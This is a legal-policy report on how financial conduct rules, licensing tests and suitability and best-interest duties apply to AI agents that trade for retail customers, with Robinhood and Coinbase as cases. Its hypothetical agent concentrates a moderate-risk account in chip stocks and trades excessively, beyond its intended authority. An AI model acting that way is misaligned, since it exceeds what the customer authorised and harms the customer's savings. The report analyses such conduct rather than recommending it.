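# How existing financial conduct rules apply to AI agents that act for customers

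## AI agents in retail finance and the rules they meet

In retail finance, an AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as placing trades or making payments, towards a goal that a person has set. These agents reached large numbers of ordinary investors in 2026. Hardly any of the law that applies to AI agents mentions them. Legislatures and regulators wrote it for human advisers and brokers, and later for the statistical models that banks use. Much of this law consists of conduct rules, which govern how a financial firm must treat its customers, as distinct from rules on its solvency.

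Recent US government documents may call the same technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, a label that implies no particular level of ability. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

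### From the robo-adviser to the agent

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 in a separate account and wants the money to grow at moderate risk. For years the automated choice was a robo-adviser, a service that uses a fixed algorithm to build and manage a portfolio based on the customer's answers to a questionnaire. According to the *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, the questions usually cover goals, time horizon, income and other assets, and risk tolerance. Some services then choose among a few ready-made portfolios, often of exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

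A customer whose answers are rated "moderate" might get 6,000 dollars of a share fund and 4,000 dollars of a bond fund. If the share fund rises to 6,900 dollars and the bond fund stays at 4,000 dollars, shares make up 63 per cent of the account, and the algorithm moves 360 dollars from shares to bonds to return to 60 per cent. Anyone who had the questionnaire, the prices and the algorithm could have predicted that trade.

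An agent with the same 10,000 dollars starts from the instruction "grow this at moderate risk". It has to decide what "moderate" means, where to look for ideas, what to buy and when to sell. It might read company reports on Monday, buy an index fund on Tuesday and sell it on Thursday because of a headline. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, defines AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". Firms do program limits around an agent, such as a cap on how much it can trade at a time, so the definition goes too far if taken literally. But nobody decides in advance which steps the agent will take within those limits.

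Mills (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A genuine agent chooses how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person, while some products sold as "agentic" are older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. Mills adds that a model may give different answers to similar questions. Two customers who type nearly the same sentence could therefore get different portfolios, and the firm might struggle to show why.

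How much an agent chooses also depends on what the customer asks for. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) mentions "Buy $200 of Ford stock" among its simple tasks, and an agent carrying it out does little more than turn a plain-English request into an order. "Grow it at moderate risk" leaves nearly every decision to the agent, and most of the hard legal questions come from such open instructions.

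Mills uses a five-level scale to describe the human's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms. A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI. A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and recommends. An approver signs off the key steps the AI has prepared, and an observer watches it act within limits set beforehand. The customer with 10,000 dollars is an approver if the agent asks before each trade and an observer if it does not. But the scale alone cannot distinguish an agent from a robo-adviser, whose customers also do little except observe. Those customers can stay uninvolved because the robo-adviser follows fixed steps, whereas an agent's customer may stay uninvolved even though the agent's steps are not fixed in advance.

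### The firm's agent and the outside agent

Who offers the agent matters a good deal in law. A firm's agent is one that a financial firm offers to its customers. An outside agent comes from another company, and the customer connects it to an account at a financial firm, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents connect to external apps and act in them. Customers of Robinhood, a US online broker, can use both kinds. Roberts reports that the broker began allowing outside agents in May 2026 and launched its own in September.

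A broker may build its own agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a customer may connect an outside agent that runs on the same model. The two agents could make identical trades, but the broker's agent comes from a company that already holds a financial licence. Mills says plainly that firms remain responsible for the services they provide, even where they rely on third-party models or agentic tools. With an outside agent, the licensed firm may only carry out the orders it receives, while the company that made the agent may hold no financial licence.

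### Brokers, advisers, banks and their regulators

A broker carries out customers' orders to buy and sell, may also recommend investments, and traditionally earns a commission on each trade. An investment adviser gives continuing advice, often manages the portfolio, and typically charges a percentage of the account each year. Schock's *Which Financial Professional is Best for You?* gives the example of a 1.5 per cent fee, which would be 150 dollars a year on a 10,000-dollar account, however often the account trades. A broker on commission earns more when the account trades more. Many online brokers no longer charge commissions on shares, but they earn money from trading volume in other ways. This difference in pay is relevant to an AI agent that can trade all night.

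Banks take deposits, lend and process payments, so they are involved when an agent pays a bill or moves savings. They may also hold the cash shown in an investment app.

These are legal roles, and one company or person can fill more than one. Schock describes professionals who wear "two hats", as broker and as adviser. A single app may also involve several companies. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists eight affiliated subsidiaries, including separate brokers and an adviser. None of them is a bank, and outside banks issue the payment cards. The rules that protect a customer therefore depend on which company is acting and in which role.

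In the United States, the SEC oversees both brokers and advisers. It writes rules under the federal securities laws, inspects firms and brings cases against those that break the law. The SEC generally regulates advisers that manage $100 million or more, and state regulators oversee smaller ones. However, advisers that work through a website or app may register with the SEC below that threshold, according to FINRA's *Investment Advisers*.

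FINRA is a private, not-for-profit organisation, funded largely by the firms it oversees, that Congress has authorised to regulate brokers. FINRA (2024) reported more than 3,250 member firms. FINRA writes rules for these firms, examines them and punishes violations. The SEC reviews and approves FINRA's rules and regularly examines FINRA itself. FINRA has authority only over its members and the people who work for them, so its rules do not apply to a software company that makes an outside agent and is not a broker.

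Three federal agencies supervise banks, and a bank's charter determines which one takes the lead. According to the San Francisco Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that have not. All three focus mainly on "safety and soundness", meaning whether a bank manages its risks and can meet its obligations. Consumer protection is a separate task. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau generally handles it for banks with more than 10 billion dollars in assets, and a bank's ordinary supervisor handles it for smaller ones.

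The United Kingdom divides financial regulation by purpose. The FCA regulates conduct across financial services. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the solvency of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. An ordinary UK investment platform deals only with the FCA, while a bank deals with both regulators.

UK law also regulates activities more than types of firm. A business needs a regulator's authorisation to advise on investments, manage them or arrange deals in them, whatever it calls itself. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need authorisation from those that do not. Mills warns that general-purpose AI tools could come to shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight, because it may be uncertain whether what they do counts as a regulated activity.

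### What binds a firm, and how

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 or the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. These Acts set out who needs a licence and what powers the regulator has, and regulators cannot rewrite them to suit a new technology.

Regulators use those powers to make binding rules. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, requires that brokers' recommendations to retail customers be in the customer's best interest. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. FINRA is a private body, but its rules also bind its members because the SEC has to approve them, generally after public comment.

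Guidance is weaker. It explains how a regulator or its staff interpret the rules or what they consider good practice. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the agency's organisation carries the standard warning that staff guidance "has no legal force or effect". Ruppert's note on agents has a similar disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. FINRA also notes there that its rules, which it intends to be technology-neutral, still apply when a firm uses generative AI. A broker that uses an agent therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that no rule was written for agents, but the note does not explain what the existing rules require of an agent.

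Firms tend to follow guidance even when it isn't binding, because their inspectors know it. How far they must follow it is still under debate in banking. In April 2026, the bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. According to the consultancy KPMG, the regulators made clear that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new text, but would do so where poor risk management came with unsafe practices or a breach of law.

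In an examination, officials inspect a firm's records, ask how it controls its risks and tell it what to fix, often before any customer has lost money. The San Francisco Fed's *Banking* says that examiners do not run banks but do require corrective action when a bank manages its risks badly. The findings normally stay confidential, so an examiner may already have objected to a firm's AI agent without the public knowing.

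The SEC's lawyers investigate suspected violations and bring civil cases in federal court or before an administrative judge. They can seek fines, the return of illegal profits and a ban from the industry, according to the SEC's *About the Division of Enforcement*, and where possible the money goes back to the investors who lost it. Many cases end in settlements, which show what conduct the regulator was prepared to punish but do not bind later courts as a contested judgment on appeal can. This limits how much anyone can infer about AI agents from past robo-adviser cases.

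### Six questions about 10,000 dollars

In a bad outcome for the same customer, the agent buys an index fund, sells it within the week and moves 7,000 dollars into the shares of three chip makers. After forty trades in a month, the account is worth 8,200 dollars, and the customer complains.

The first question is who is regulated. The broker holding the account certainly is, but it is much less clear whether anyone acted as an investment adviser. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, name three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deployed it and the firm that licensed the tool to users. If none of them counts as an adviser, no one owes the customer an adviser's duties.

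The trades put 70% of the money in one industry, which is hard to reconcile with moderate risk. Suitability rules require a recommendation to fit the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for risk. A recommendation is a firm's suggestion that the customer take some investment action. An agent that simply bought the shares may not have made one, so the rules may not apply.

An agent that makes forty trades in a month may also be serving the firm's interest rather than the customer's, particularly if the firm earns money on each trade. That would be a serious matter for an adviser, who owes the client a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of care and loyalty), while a broker that only executes orders owes the client much less.

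The firm will answer that the customer authorised all of it. Discretionary authority is a customer's permission for someone else to trade without asking each time, and the customer did tell the agent to go ahead. But the instruction was only a few words long and included nothing about chip makers, concentration or when to stop. Ruppert lists, among other risks, an agent that goes beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and with an instruction this short, the actual and intended scope can differ widely.

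Brokers have to supervise the people who deal with customers. The usual methods assume an employee whom a manager can question and whose habits the manager comes to know. Ruppert concedes that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability those methods depend on.

The last question is who tested the agent before it handled the customer's money. Banks have long had people independent of a model's developers validate it by checking that it is sound and works as intended. An agent may have no obvious validator, because the broker did not build the model, the developer did not know the customer, and the customer saw only a text box. The OCC and its fellow bank regulators excluded agentic AI from their new model risk guidance, saying that it is novel and changing quickly.

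## Who needs a licence when an agent gives advice or trades

Under US securities law, a broker or an adviser has to be a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, so software cannot hold a licence. When an agent moves 7,000 of the customer's 10,000 dollars into chip makers, the question is whether the businesses behind it need one: the broker that holds the account, the company that offers the agent and the developer of the AI model. The broker usually offers a firm's agent, while the developer offers an outside agent such as ChatGPT or Claude.

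### What makes a company an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about whether to buy or sell them. A company must meet every part of this definition for the Act to apply to it.

The advice has to be about securities, so a chatbot's suggestion to pay off a credit card does not count. But SEC staff said in 1987 guidance that advice can count even if it names no particular security, so "keep 60 per cent in shares" probably does. An agent's maker is not exempt just because the agent buys shares without first suggesting them. In *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that people who trade a client's money themselves are not advising anyone.

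Compensation is easy to show because the 1987 guidance covers any economic benefit, even if the customer pays no separate fee for advice. A monthly chatbot subscription could qualify, as could the extra trading revenue that an agent brings to a broker.

A developer's best argument is that it is not in the business of giving investment advice. A company can be in that business even if advice is not its main activity. SEC staff consider whether the company presents itself as an adviser and whether it gives specific investment advice more than rarely. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can truthfully say that it sells no advisory service, but it would struggle to show that its model rarely tells people which shares to buy if many users ask it that every day.

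A broker is excluded from the definition of an investment adviser if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no "special compensation" for it. In 2019 the SEC said that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside this exclusion. A broker whose AI agent may buy and sell anything without asking the customer has therefore probably become an investment adviser if the law treats the agent's choices as the broker's, but not if it treats them as the customer's.

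### The publisher's exclusion and *Lowe*

Congress also excluded the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular investments, and the SEC sued to stop him.

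The Supreme Court sided with Lowe. Every subscriber received the same newsletter, Lowe did not time the issues to particular market events, and the SEC had not shown that he was secretly promoting shares he owned. He did not need to register as long as his communications stayed "entirely impersonal". Three justices agreed with the result but thought that the Act covered Lowe and that the First Amendment did not allow the government to stop him publishing. A developer might one day make a similar First Amendment argument about its model's answers.

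The exclusion fits some of the companies involved with an agent better than others. Robinhood sells its agent customers subscriptions to outside data services, such as an options feed for $30 a month. A vendor that sends identical data to every subscriber looks much like Lowe. The agent's service is hardly impersonal, because it reads the feed alongside one customer's holdings and instructions and buys particular options for that customer.

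A developer could reply that it publishes one model to everybody and that the customer supplies all the personal details, but this seems weak to the extent that the model's answers depend on those details. *SEC v. Terry's Tips* (2006) also weighs against it. Subscribers to an options newsletter had arranged for their brokers to carry out its trades automatically, and a federal court in Vermont refused to dismiss the SEC's claim that the publisher was acting as an adviser. This was only an early ruling, but the arrangement was fairly similar to a chatbot connected to a customer's brokerage account.

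### What makes a company a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as anyone "in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Courts consider whether a company finds customers, holds their money, routes orders, advises on the merits of a trade and, above all, takes a payment for each transaction.

Robinhood is plainly a broker when it carries out the orders. The maker of an outside agent is harder to classify. Its software writes and submits orders, which sounds like taking part in a transaction, but the company may hold no customer money and charge a flat subscription however often the agent trades. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, had acted as an unregistered broker through its Wallet software. The software helped users find prices and trade from holdings they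 controlled themselves, and the judge did not think this made Coinbase a broker, even though it charged a 1 per cent fee. The ruling would help a developer whose agent only passes on an order such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". It would help less if the agent also decides what to buy and when to sell.

A developer that only supplies a model to a broker is less likely to meet either definition, because it does not deal with the customer and the broker decides what the model can do in the account.

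### When information becomes a recommendation

A licensed broker has much greater duties to a retail customer once it makes a recommendation, because suitability and best-interest requirements then apply. No rule defines "recommendation". In 2001 guidance for online brokers, FINRA's predecessor considered whether a customer could reasonably take a message as a call to act, and how closely the firm had tailored it to that customer. The SEC kept this approach in Regulation Best Interest.

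The 2001 examples apply well to agents. A search tool that lets customers filter shares by their own criteria generally makes no recommendation, but a tool makes one if it uses a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance to display specific securities to buy. A firm's agent that proposes three chip makers to a customer who asks for "moderate risk" looks like the second tool.

But the recommendation has to be the broker's own, and an outside agent's suggestions come from another company. An agent that only trades might not make any recommendation.

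### Robinhood's two products

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026 and named Robinhood Financial LLC, a registered broker, as the provider of brokerage services. The customer chooses which AI company supplies the agent. The agent can trade only with the money in a separate account, but it can read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The service began with shares only. Finder, a comparison site, has since listed options and cryptocurrency as available too, and cites Robinhood's figures of about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

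Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. On its help page, it classes the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". This wording closely follows the legal tests. If Robinhood recommends nothing and decides nothing, it is not an adviser and owes no best-interest duty for the trades. Yet Robinhood also promised in its May announcement that support staff could review what a customer had asked the agent to do and what the agent then did, so it can check at least some of the agents' conduct afterwards.

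Robinhood (2026) then announced its own agents, "fully embedded" in its app, on 29 September. The customer names the agent and picks a model, and Roberts saw two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on offer. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The agent asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Either way, the customer bears the loss from a bad trade, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026).

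It is less clear which company legally provides this agent. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertised the in-app agents above a disclaimer about connecting "a third-party AI agent". The page named Robinhood Financial as the broker and did not mention Robinhood Asset Management, the group's registered adviser. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agreement for the in-app agents in early November, though the company had revised its general customer agreement on 30 September.

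Robinhood's terms for employees testing the agent, the *AI Agent Agreement*, are more explicit. They describe the agent as a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model, at that stage Anthropic's. Robinhood supplies the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. The terms also state that the model generates the output, that the output is not Robinhood's recommendation and that the user directs the strategy. The public terms may differ, but company executives made much the same case to Roberts, comparing the agent's suggestions to answers from the internet or a friend.

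The comparison with a friend is weak because a broker does not choose its customers' friends, give them trading tools or put them inside its app. Robinhood's position is stronger when the customer writes a precise strategy and the agent only carries it out. If the customer's instruction is "grow this at moderate risk", somebody else has to decide what to buy, and Robinhood built most of the system that makes that decision.

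A disclaimer cannot remove a duty that arises from the facts, because both the Exchange Act and the Advisers Act void any contract term that waives compliance with them. It may still be evidence of what the customer understood, which can affect whether a message counts as a recommendation.

### Coinbase's registered adviser

In 2026, Coinbase accepted adviser status for a product with less freedom to act. The product, Coinbase Advisor, is a chat service that builds portfolios and suggests trades. Coinbase offers it through Coinbase Advisors, LLC, and that company, not the model it uses, is registered with the SEC.

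Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that advisers must give retail clients, states that the company must act in the client's best interest, a promise that Robinhood avoids. The company only gives advice, and the client must approve every action. It does not monitor clients' accounts, but it periodically reviews the model's outputs to check that recommendations remain consistent with the programme's stated aims.

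The service charges no advisory fee, but Coinbase Advisors may share in the revenue that its affiliates earn when clients trade, which it discloses as a conflict of interest. Its registration shows that a company can run a chatbot as an adviser and accept the duties, but not that the chatbot gives good advice. Coinbase warns that the chatbot's outputs may be inaccurate or incomplete.

According to The Defiant, Coinbase also launched a separate service on 11 June, Coinbase for Agents, which lets outside systems such as ChatGPT or Claude trade from a sub-account within limits that the user sets. The group's registered adviser, by contrast, has to ask the customer before it acts, so a customer who wants more automation may end up with less legal protection.

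### The questions before the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors. Eight House Democrats signed, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), the lawmakers ask whether a broker's duties change when a customer chooses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They ask whether those who provide or control an agent must act in the user's best interest. They also ask what the SEC approved before launch, whether it has required limits on funding and order size, and whether it needs more power from Congress. They note that AI firms have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory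 framework".

The members of the minority party who wrote to the SEC asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported on 13 August that it had found no public reply. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so the SEC did not have to answer publicly, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters in private.

Atkins had already set out a general position in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and promised not to dictate which models firms use. He held up the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s as an example to follow. The agency first gave firms case-by-case relief, then wrote tailored rules once the market had matured. He was speaking for himself and not for the Commission.

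Atkins also said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". For Robinhood's in-app agent, that is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer of all responsibility for losses. It is much less clear how the statement applies to outside agents, as elmerdata.ai points out, because the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two. Any of the three might have deployed it. Atkins said that the SEC should reconsider how the broker definition applies to software, following an April staff statement on user interfaces, but he was discussing blockchain-based markets.

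### Should a broker that only connects an agent owe more?

Even a broker that makes no recommendations must seek the best terms reasonably available when it executes an order. If it has direct access to an exchange, it also needs automatic controls that block orders that are clearly erroneous or exceed credit limits. These requirements would not have stopped the customer's agent from putting 70 per cent of the account into chip makers.

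The first argument for leaving it there is the customer's freedom. Investors have always acted on newspaper columns and tips from relatives, and nobody expects brokers to vet that advice. A broker also sees only the orders that an outside agent sends. To judge whether those orders suit the customer, it would need to know what the customer told the agent, which may mean reading private conversations on another company's service. Brokers with that duty might well allow only their own agents. Some customers would then go back to the unofficial connections that Robinhood says its service replaces, which have fewer controls.

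One argument for giving the broker duties beyond execution is that an agent, unlike a newspaper, can place forty orders in a month. The broker builds the connection, decides which orders an agent may send through it and can shut it off. It also promotes the service and may earn more as trading rises. The agent's developer might hold no financial licence, so if the broker only has to execute orders, there may be no regulated company with a duty to notice that a "moderate risk" account has become a bet on one industry. Customers may not expect this lack of oversight when their account is with a registered broker.

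These arguments partly concern different duties. A broker that cannot see the customer's instructions cannot easily judge each trade, and a full best-interest duty for every order would make it responsible for another company's software. But it can cap order sizes, keep a log, require approval for unusual trades and warn the customer when losses or trading volumes jump. The Foster and Sherman letter lists several such controls, and Robinhood already offers some of them voluntarily. Requiring them would be a modest step compared with treating the broker as an adviser. The case for going further is stronger when the broker selects the models and supplies the agent itself.

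### The UK test

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business commits a crime if it carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Its customers can generally refuse to honour the resulting agreements and recover their money.

Three regulated activities matter most for an investment agent. Advising means giving an investor advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Arranging means making arrangements for someone else to buy or sell investments, but excludes merely providing a means of communication. Managing means exercising discretion over another person's investments. Payment services come under separate regulations, which cover companies that start payments from a customer's bank account or gather information from it.

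In the UK, an agent that recommends a fund may be giving advice, and one that sends the order may be arranging the deal. If a customer tells the agent to grow their money at moderate risk and it trades without asking them, its provider may be managing investments. US courts have stretched the idea of advice to cover such trading, but the UK does not need to because managing investments is a separate category. The advice test can be stricter for a technology company than for a bank. Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission to advise only when they make a personal recommendation, but the older, wider definition still applies to unauthorised companies.

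The FCA applied these principles to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that, according to the FCA, a company cannot escape authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and the regulator would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. The FCA also noted that Parliament sets the boundary.

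The regulator also warned companies that an app launched only to present financial information may later gain functions that require authorisation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). For example, an app might first show a customer's balances, then suggest particular funds, and finally place the orders and move the cash to pay for them. Each addition needs its own legal check, even if it looks small to the engineers.

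An outside agent may gain a new function from someone other than its developer. Once a broker opens a connection through the Model Context Protocol, customers can link any compatible chatbot to it and trade through the chatbot. After the Mills study, the FCA is considering whether some AI services have begun to resemble regulated advice, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*. For a general-purpose agent, the answer may depend on which services its users have connected it to at the time.

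## Suitability and best interest

For decades, US brokers' recommendations had to meet the suitability standard, which FINRA now sets out in Rule 2111. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has governed recommendations to retail customers, and Rule 2111 covers only other recommendations, such as those to institutions. Rule 2111 still matters for AI agents because the SEC built the rule's three tests into Regulation Best Interest.

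### The three tests in Rule 2111

The reasonable-basis test in FINRA's *2111. Suitability* concerns the investment itself. A broker must study it closely enough to understand its risks and rewards, and must reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends an investment without understanding it breaks the rule even if it suits the buyer. The broker still breaks the rule if a committee at the firm approved the investment, according to FINRA's published answers to firms' questions.

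The customer-specific test compares the recommendation with the customer's investment profile. The rule names nine parts of that profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need cash) and risk tolerance. A broker must make a reasonable effort to find out each one unless it documents why that one is irrelevant. It must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

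To pass the quantitative test, a broker needs reason to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive when taken together, even if each is sensible alone. Until June 2020, FINRA also had to show that the broker controlled the account, either formally or because the customer routinely followed its advice. This requirement, which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) proposed to drop, in effect made customers admit that they could not judge the advice they received. A broker whose agent recommends too many trades therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the customer was free to refuse them.

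### The four obligations in Regulation Best Interest

Regulation Best Interest also bars a broker from putting its own interests ahead of the customer's when it makes a recommendation. A broker complies by meeting four obligations.

The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer in writing that it is acting as a broker, what its service costs and covers, and what conflicts of interest it has. The care obligation contains the three tests from Rule 2111, with "best interest" in place of "suitable", and requires the broker to always consider cost. The SEC also expects a broker to consider reasonable alternatives among the products it offers. A broker that sells two nearly identical funds, one charging 1 per cent a year and the other 0.1 per cent, needs a good reason to recommend the more expensive one.

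Under the conflict of interest obligation, a broker must have written policies for identifying its conflicts and disclosing or eliminating them. The compliance obligation requires written policies for following the regulation as a whole. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a note by the law firm Debevoise, points brokers to the same disclosure, care and conflict duties.

The stricter parts of the conflict obligation fit an agent badly because they deal with salespeople. A broker must reduce incentives that lead individual employees to favour the firm or themselves, and must abolish sales contests for particular securities. An agent earns no bonus, but a broker that makes money from trading volume could tune its agent to trade more often. The broker would have to disclose or eliminate that conflict, and the general ban on putting its own interests first would still apply. However, the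 duty to reduce the incentive might not apply unless the incentive also affected an employee, such as a manager whose pay depends on trading revenue.

### How robo-advisers met the tests

Most robo-advisers are registered as investment advisers, though brokers have offered similar tools. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty includes giving suitable advice. The software usually turns a customer's questionnaire answers into a risk score, then uses the score to select a model portfolio.

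This made the tests fairly easy to apply. A committee could meet the reasonable-basis test by studying a short list of funds before any customer bought them. The questionnaire and score were used to meet the customer-specific test. Excessive trading was seldom a danger, because the software traded mainly to restore the planned mix. FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice*, a March 2016 review of such tools, describes one firm that did this when a portfolio had drifted by 3 per cent.

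The review also found weaknesses. Customer-facing tools asked four to twelve questions, and most firms sorted everyone into five to eight profiles. Some firms averaged contradictory answers, which FINRA called a poor practice. If a customer scores 2 out of 10 on a question about losses and 8 on a question about gains, the average is 5 and the customer gets the "moderate" portfolio, although neither answer was moderate. FINRA preferred that firms ask the customer again, or at least use the more cautious answer.

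FINRA also distinguished a customer's willingness to take risks from their capacity to bear losses. A 25-year-old saving for retirement can usually wait for a recovery, but one saving for graduate school in three years may have to sell while prices are down, even if both are willing to take risks. Some customers should not invest until they have paid off debts or built up savings. FINRA found firms that checked for this, including one that asked how much income customers had left each month after expenses.

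Different tools recommended very different portfolios for the same customer. FINRA cited a comparison by Cerulli Associates, a research firm, of the portfolios that seven tools recommended for the retirement savings of an imaginary 27-year-old. The share in equities ranged from 51 to 90 per cent. If share prices fell by 30 per cent, a customer with $10,000 invested would lose about $1,530 in the portfolio with the smallest equity share and $2,700 in the one with the largest. FINRA did not say that either portfolio was wrong, and both might well pass a suitability test, which rules out bad matches but does not identify the best one.

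SEC staff were similarly flexible in 2017. They set no minimum number of questions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) explained, but advised firms to check whether the answers provided enough information and to flag any that were inconsistent. The staff also observed that many questionnaires gave customers no room to explain an answer.

### When the goal is one sentence

A customer who tells an agent to "grow this at moderate risk" has given it two of the nine parts of an investment profile, an objective and a rough risk tolerance. A broker's own agent that recommends shares on that basis alone has probably not made the effort the rule requires.

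"Moderate" also leaves out the most important detail, which is how large a loss the customer can bear. A customer may mean that losing $500 would be unpleasant but bearable, while a model may take the word to mean the conventional mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. That mix lost about a sixth of its value in 2022, which would be more than $1,600 on this account.

The agent can ask the customer for the information it needs. FINRA accepts that asking is normally enough, and that a broker may rely on the reply unless warning signs suggest it is wrong. If a customer wants the money to grow fast and never lose value, the firm has to find out which aim matters more to the customer.

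Inferring the profile from conversation is riskier. If a customer mentions a new baby, a rented flat and having bought shares during the last crash, a model might classify them as young, with a long time horizon and a high tolerance for risk. But a customer with a new baby and a rented flat could equally want the money for a house next year. FINRA does not allow brokers to make assumptions about facts that a customer has declined to give. Guessing at facts that nobody asked for is not quite the same, but a broker would have trouble defending the guess when they could have asked the customer.

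The agent may also see only part of the customer's wealth. If the customer has another $200,000 in index funds, the $7,000 in chip makers is about 3 per cent of the total, and perhaps harmless. FINRA lets a broker judge a recommendation against the whole portfolio, but only if the broker knows what the portfolio contains and the customer has agreed to this. Otherwise the broker has to judge the recommendation by the profile the customer gave for the $10,000 account.

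The reasonable-basis test raises a separate problem because it depends on what the firm or someone working for it understands, and a model is neither. Staff can study a dozen funds in advance, but not the several thousand companies an agent might pick from. A firm could limit its agent to an approved list, though the customer would then lose some of the freedom that made an agent attractive.

### Many small decisions

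Brokers and regulators usually apply these tests to one recommendation at a time, but Robinhood's own agents can run "Loops", standing instructions to check the market every morning or look for trades overnight. Roberts reported in September that agents were transacting on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, and that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for outside agents. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, so the figure presumably includes price checks and other requests as well as trades.

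If a broker has discretion over an account, FINRA treats each trade as an implied recommendation. A broker whose own agent trades without asking would therefore need to meet the tests for each trade, if the law treats the agent's choices as the broker's. If the agent proposes a trade and waits for approval, the proposal looks like a recommendation.

Deciding to do nothing may also count as a recommendation. Rule 2111 does not cover a broker's silence about a holding. But when the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it said that a broker that agrees to monitor an account implicitly recommends holding the investments if it leaves the account unchanged at a scheduled review. On that reading, an AI agent that a broker provides to review an account every trading day could make about 250 recommendations a year without placing an order. The broker would argue that it had agreed to supply software,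 not to monitor the account.

Small trades can add up to a position that nobody would have recommended as a single trade. An agent that buys $350 of chip makers' shares twenty times ends up with $7,000 of them. Each purchase is 3.5 per cent of the account, and the rules do not specify which one makes the position too large, so the firm has to set its own limit. If the limit were 20 per cent in any one industry, the firm's software would block the sixth purchase. FINRA's 2016 review suggested asking whether a tool considers concentration, and at what level.

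### Measuring excessive trading

Regulators use two figures to judge whether trading is excessive. The turnover rate is a year's purchases divided by the average amount invested, so it shows roughly how many times the account's holdings were replaced that year. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return a customer needs just to cover commissions and other expenses. According to FINRA's 2018 notice, a turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 per cent generally indicates excessive trading. FINRA describes a cost-to-equity ratio above 12 per cent as very strong evidence of excessive trading.

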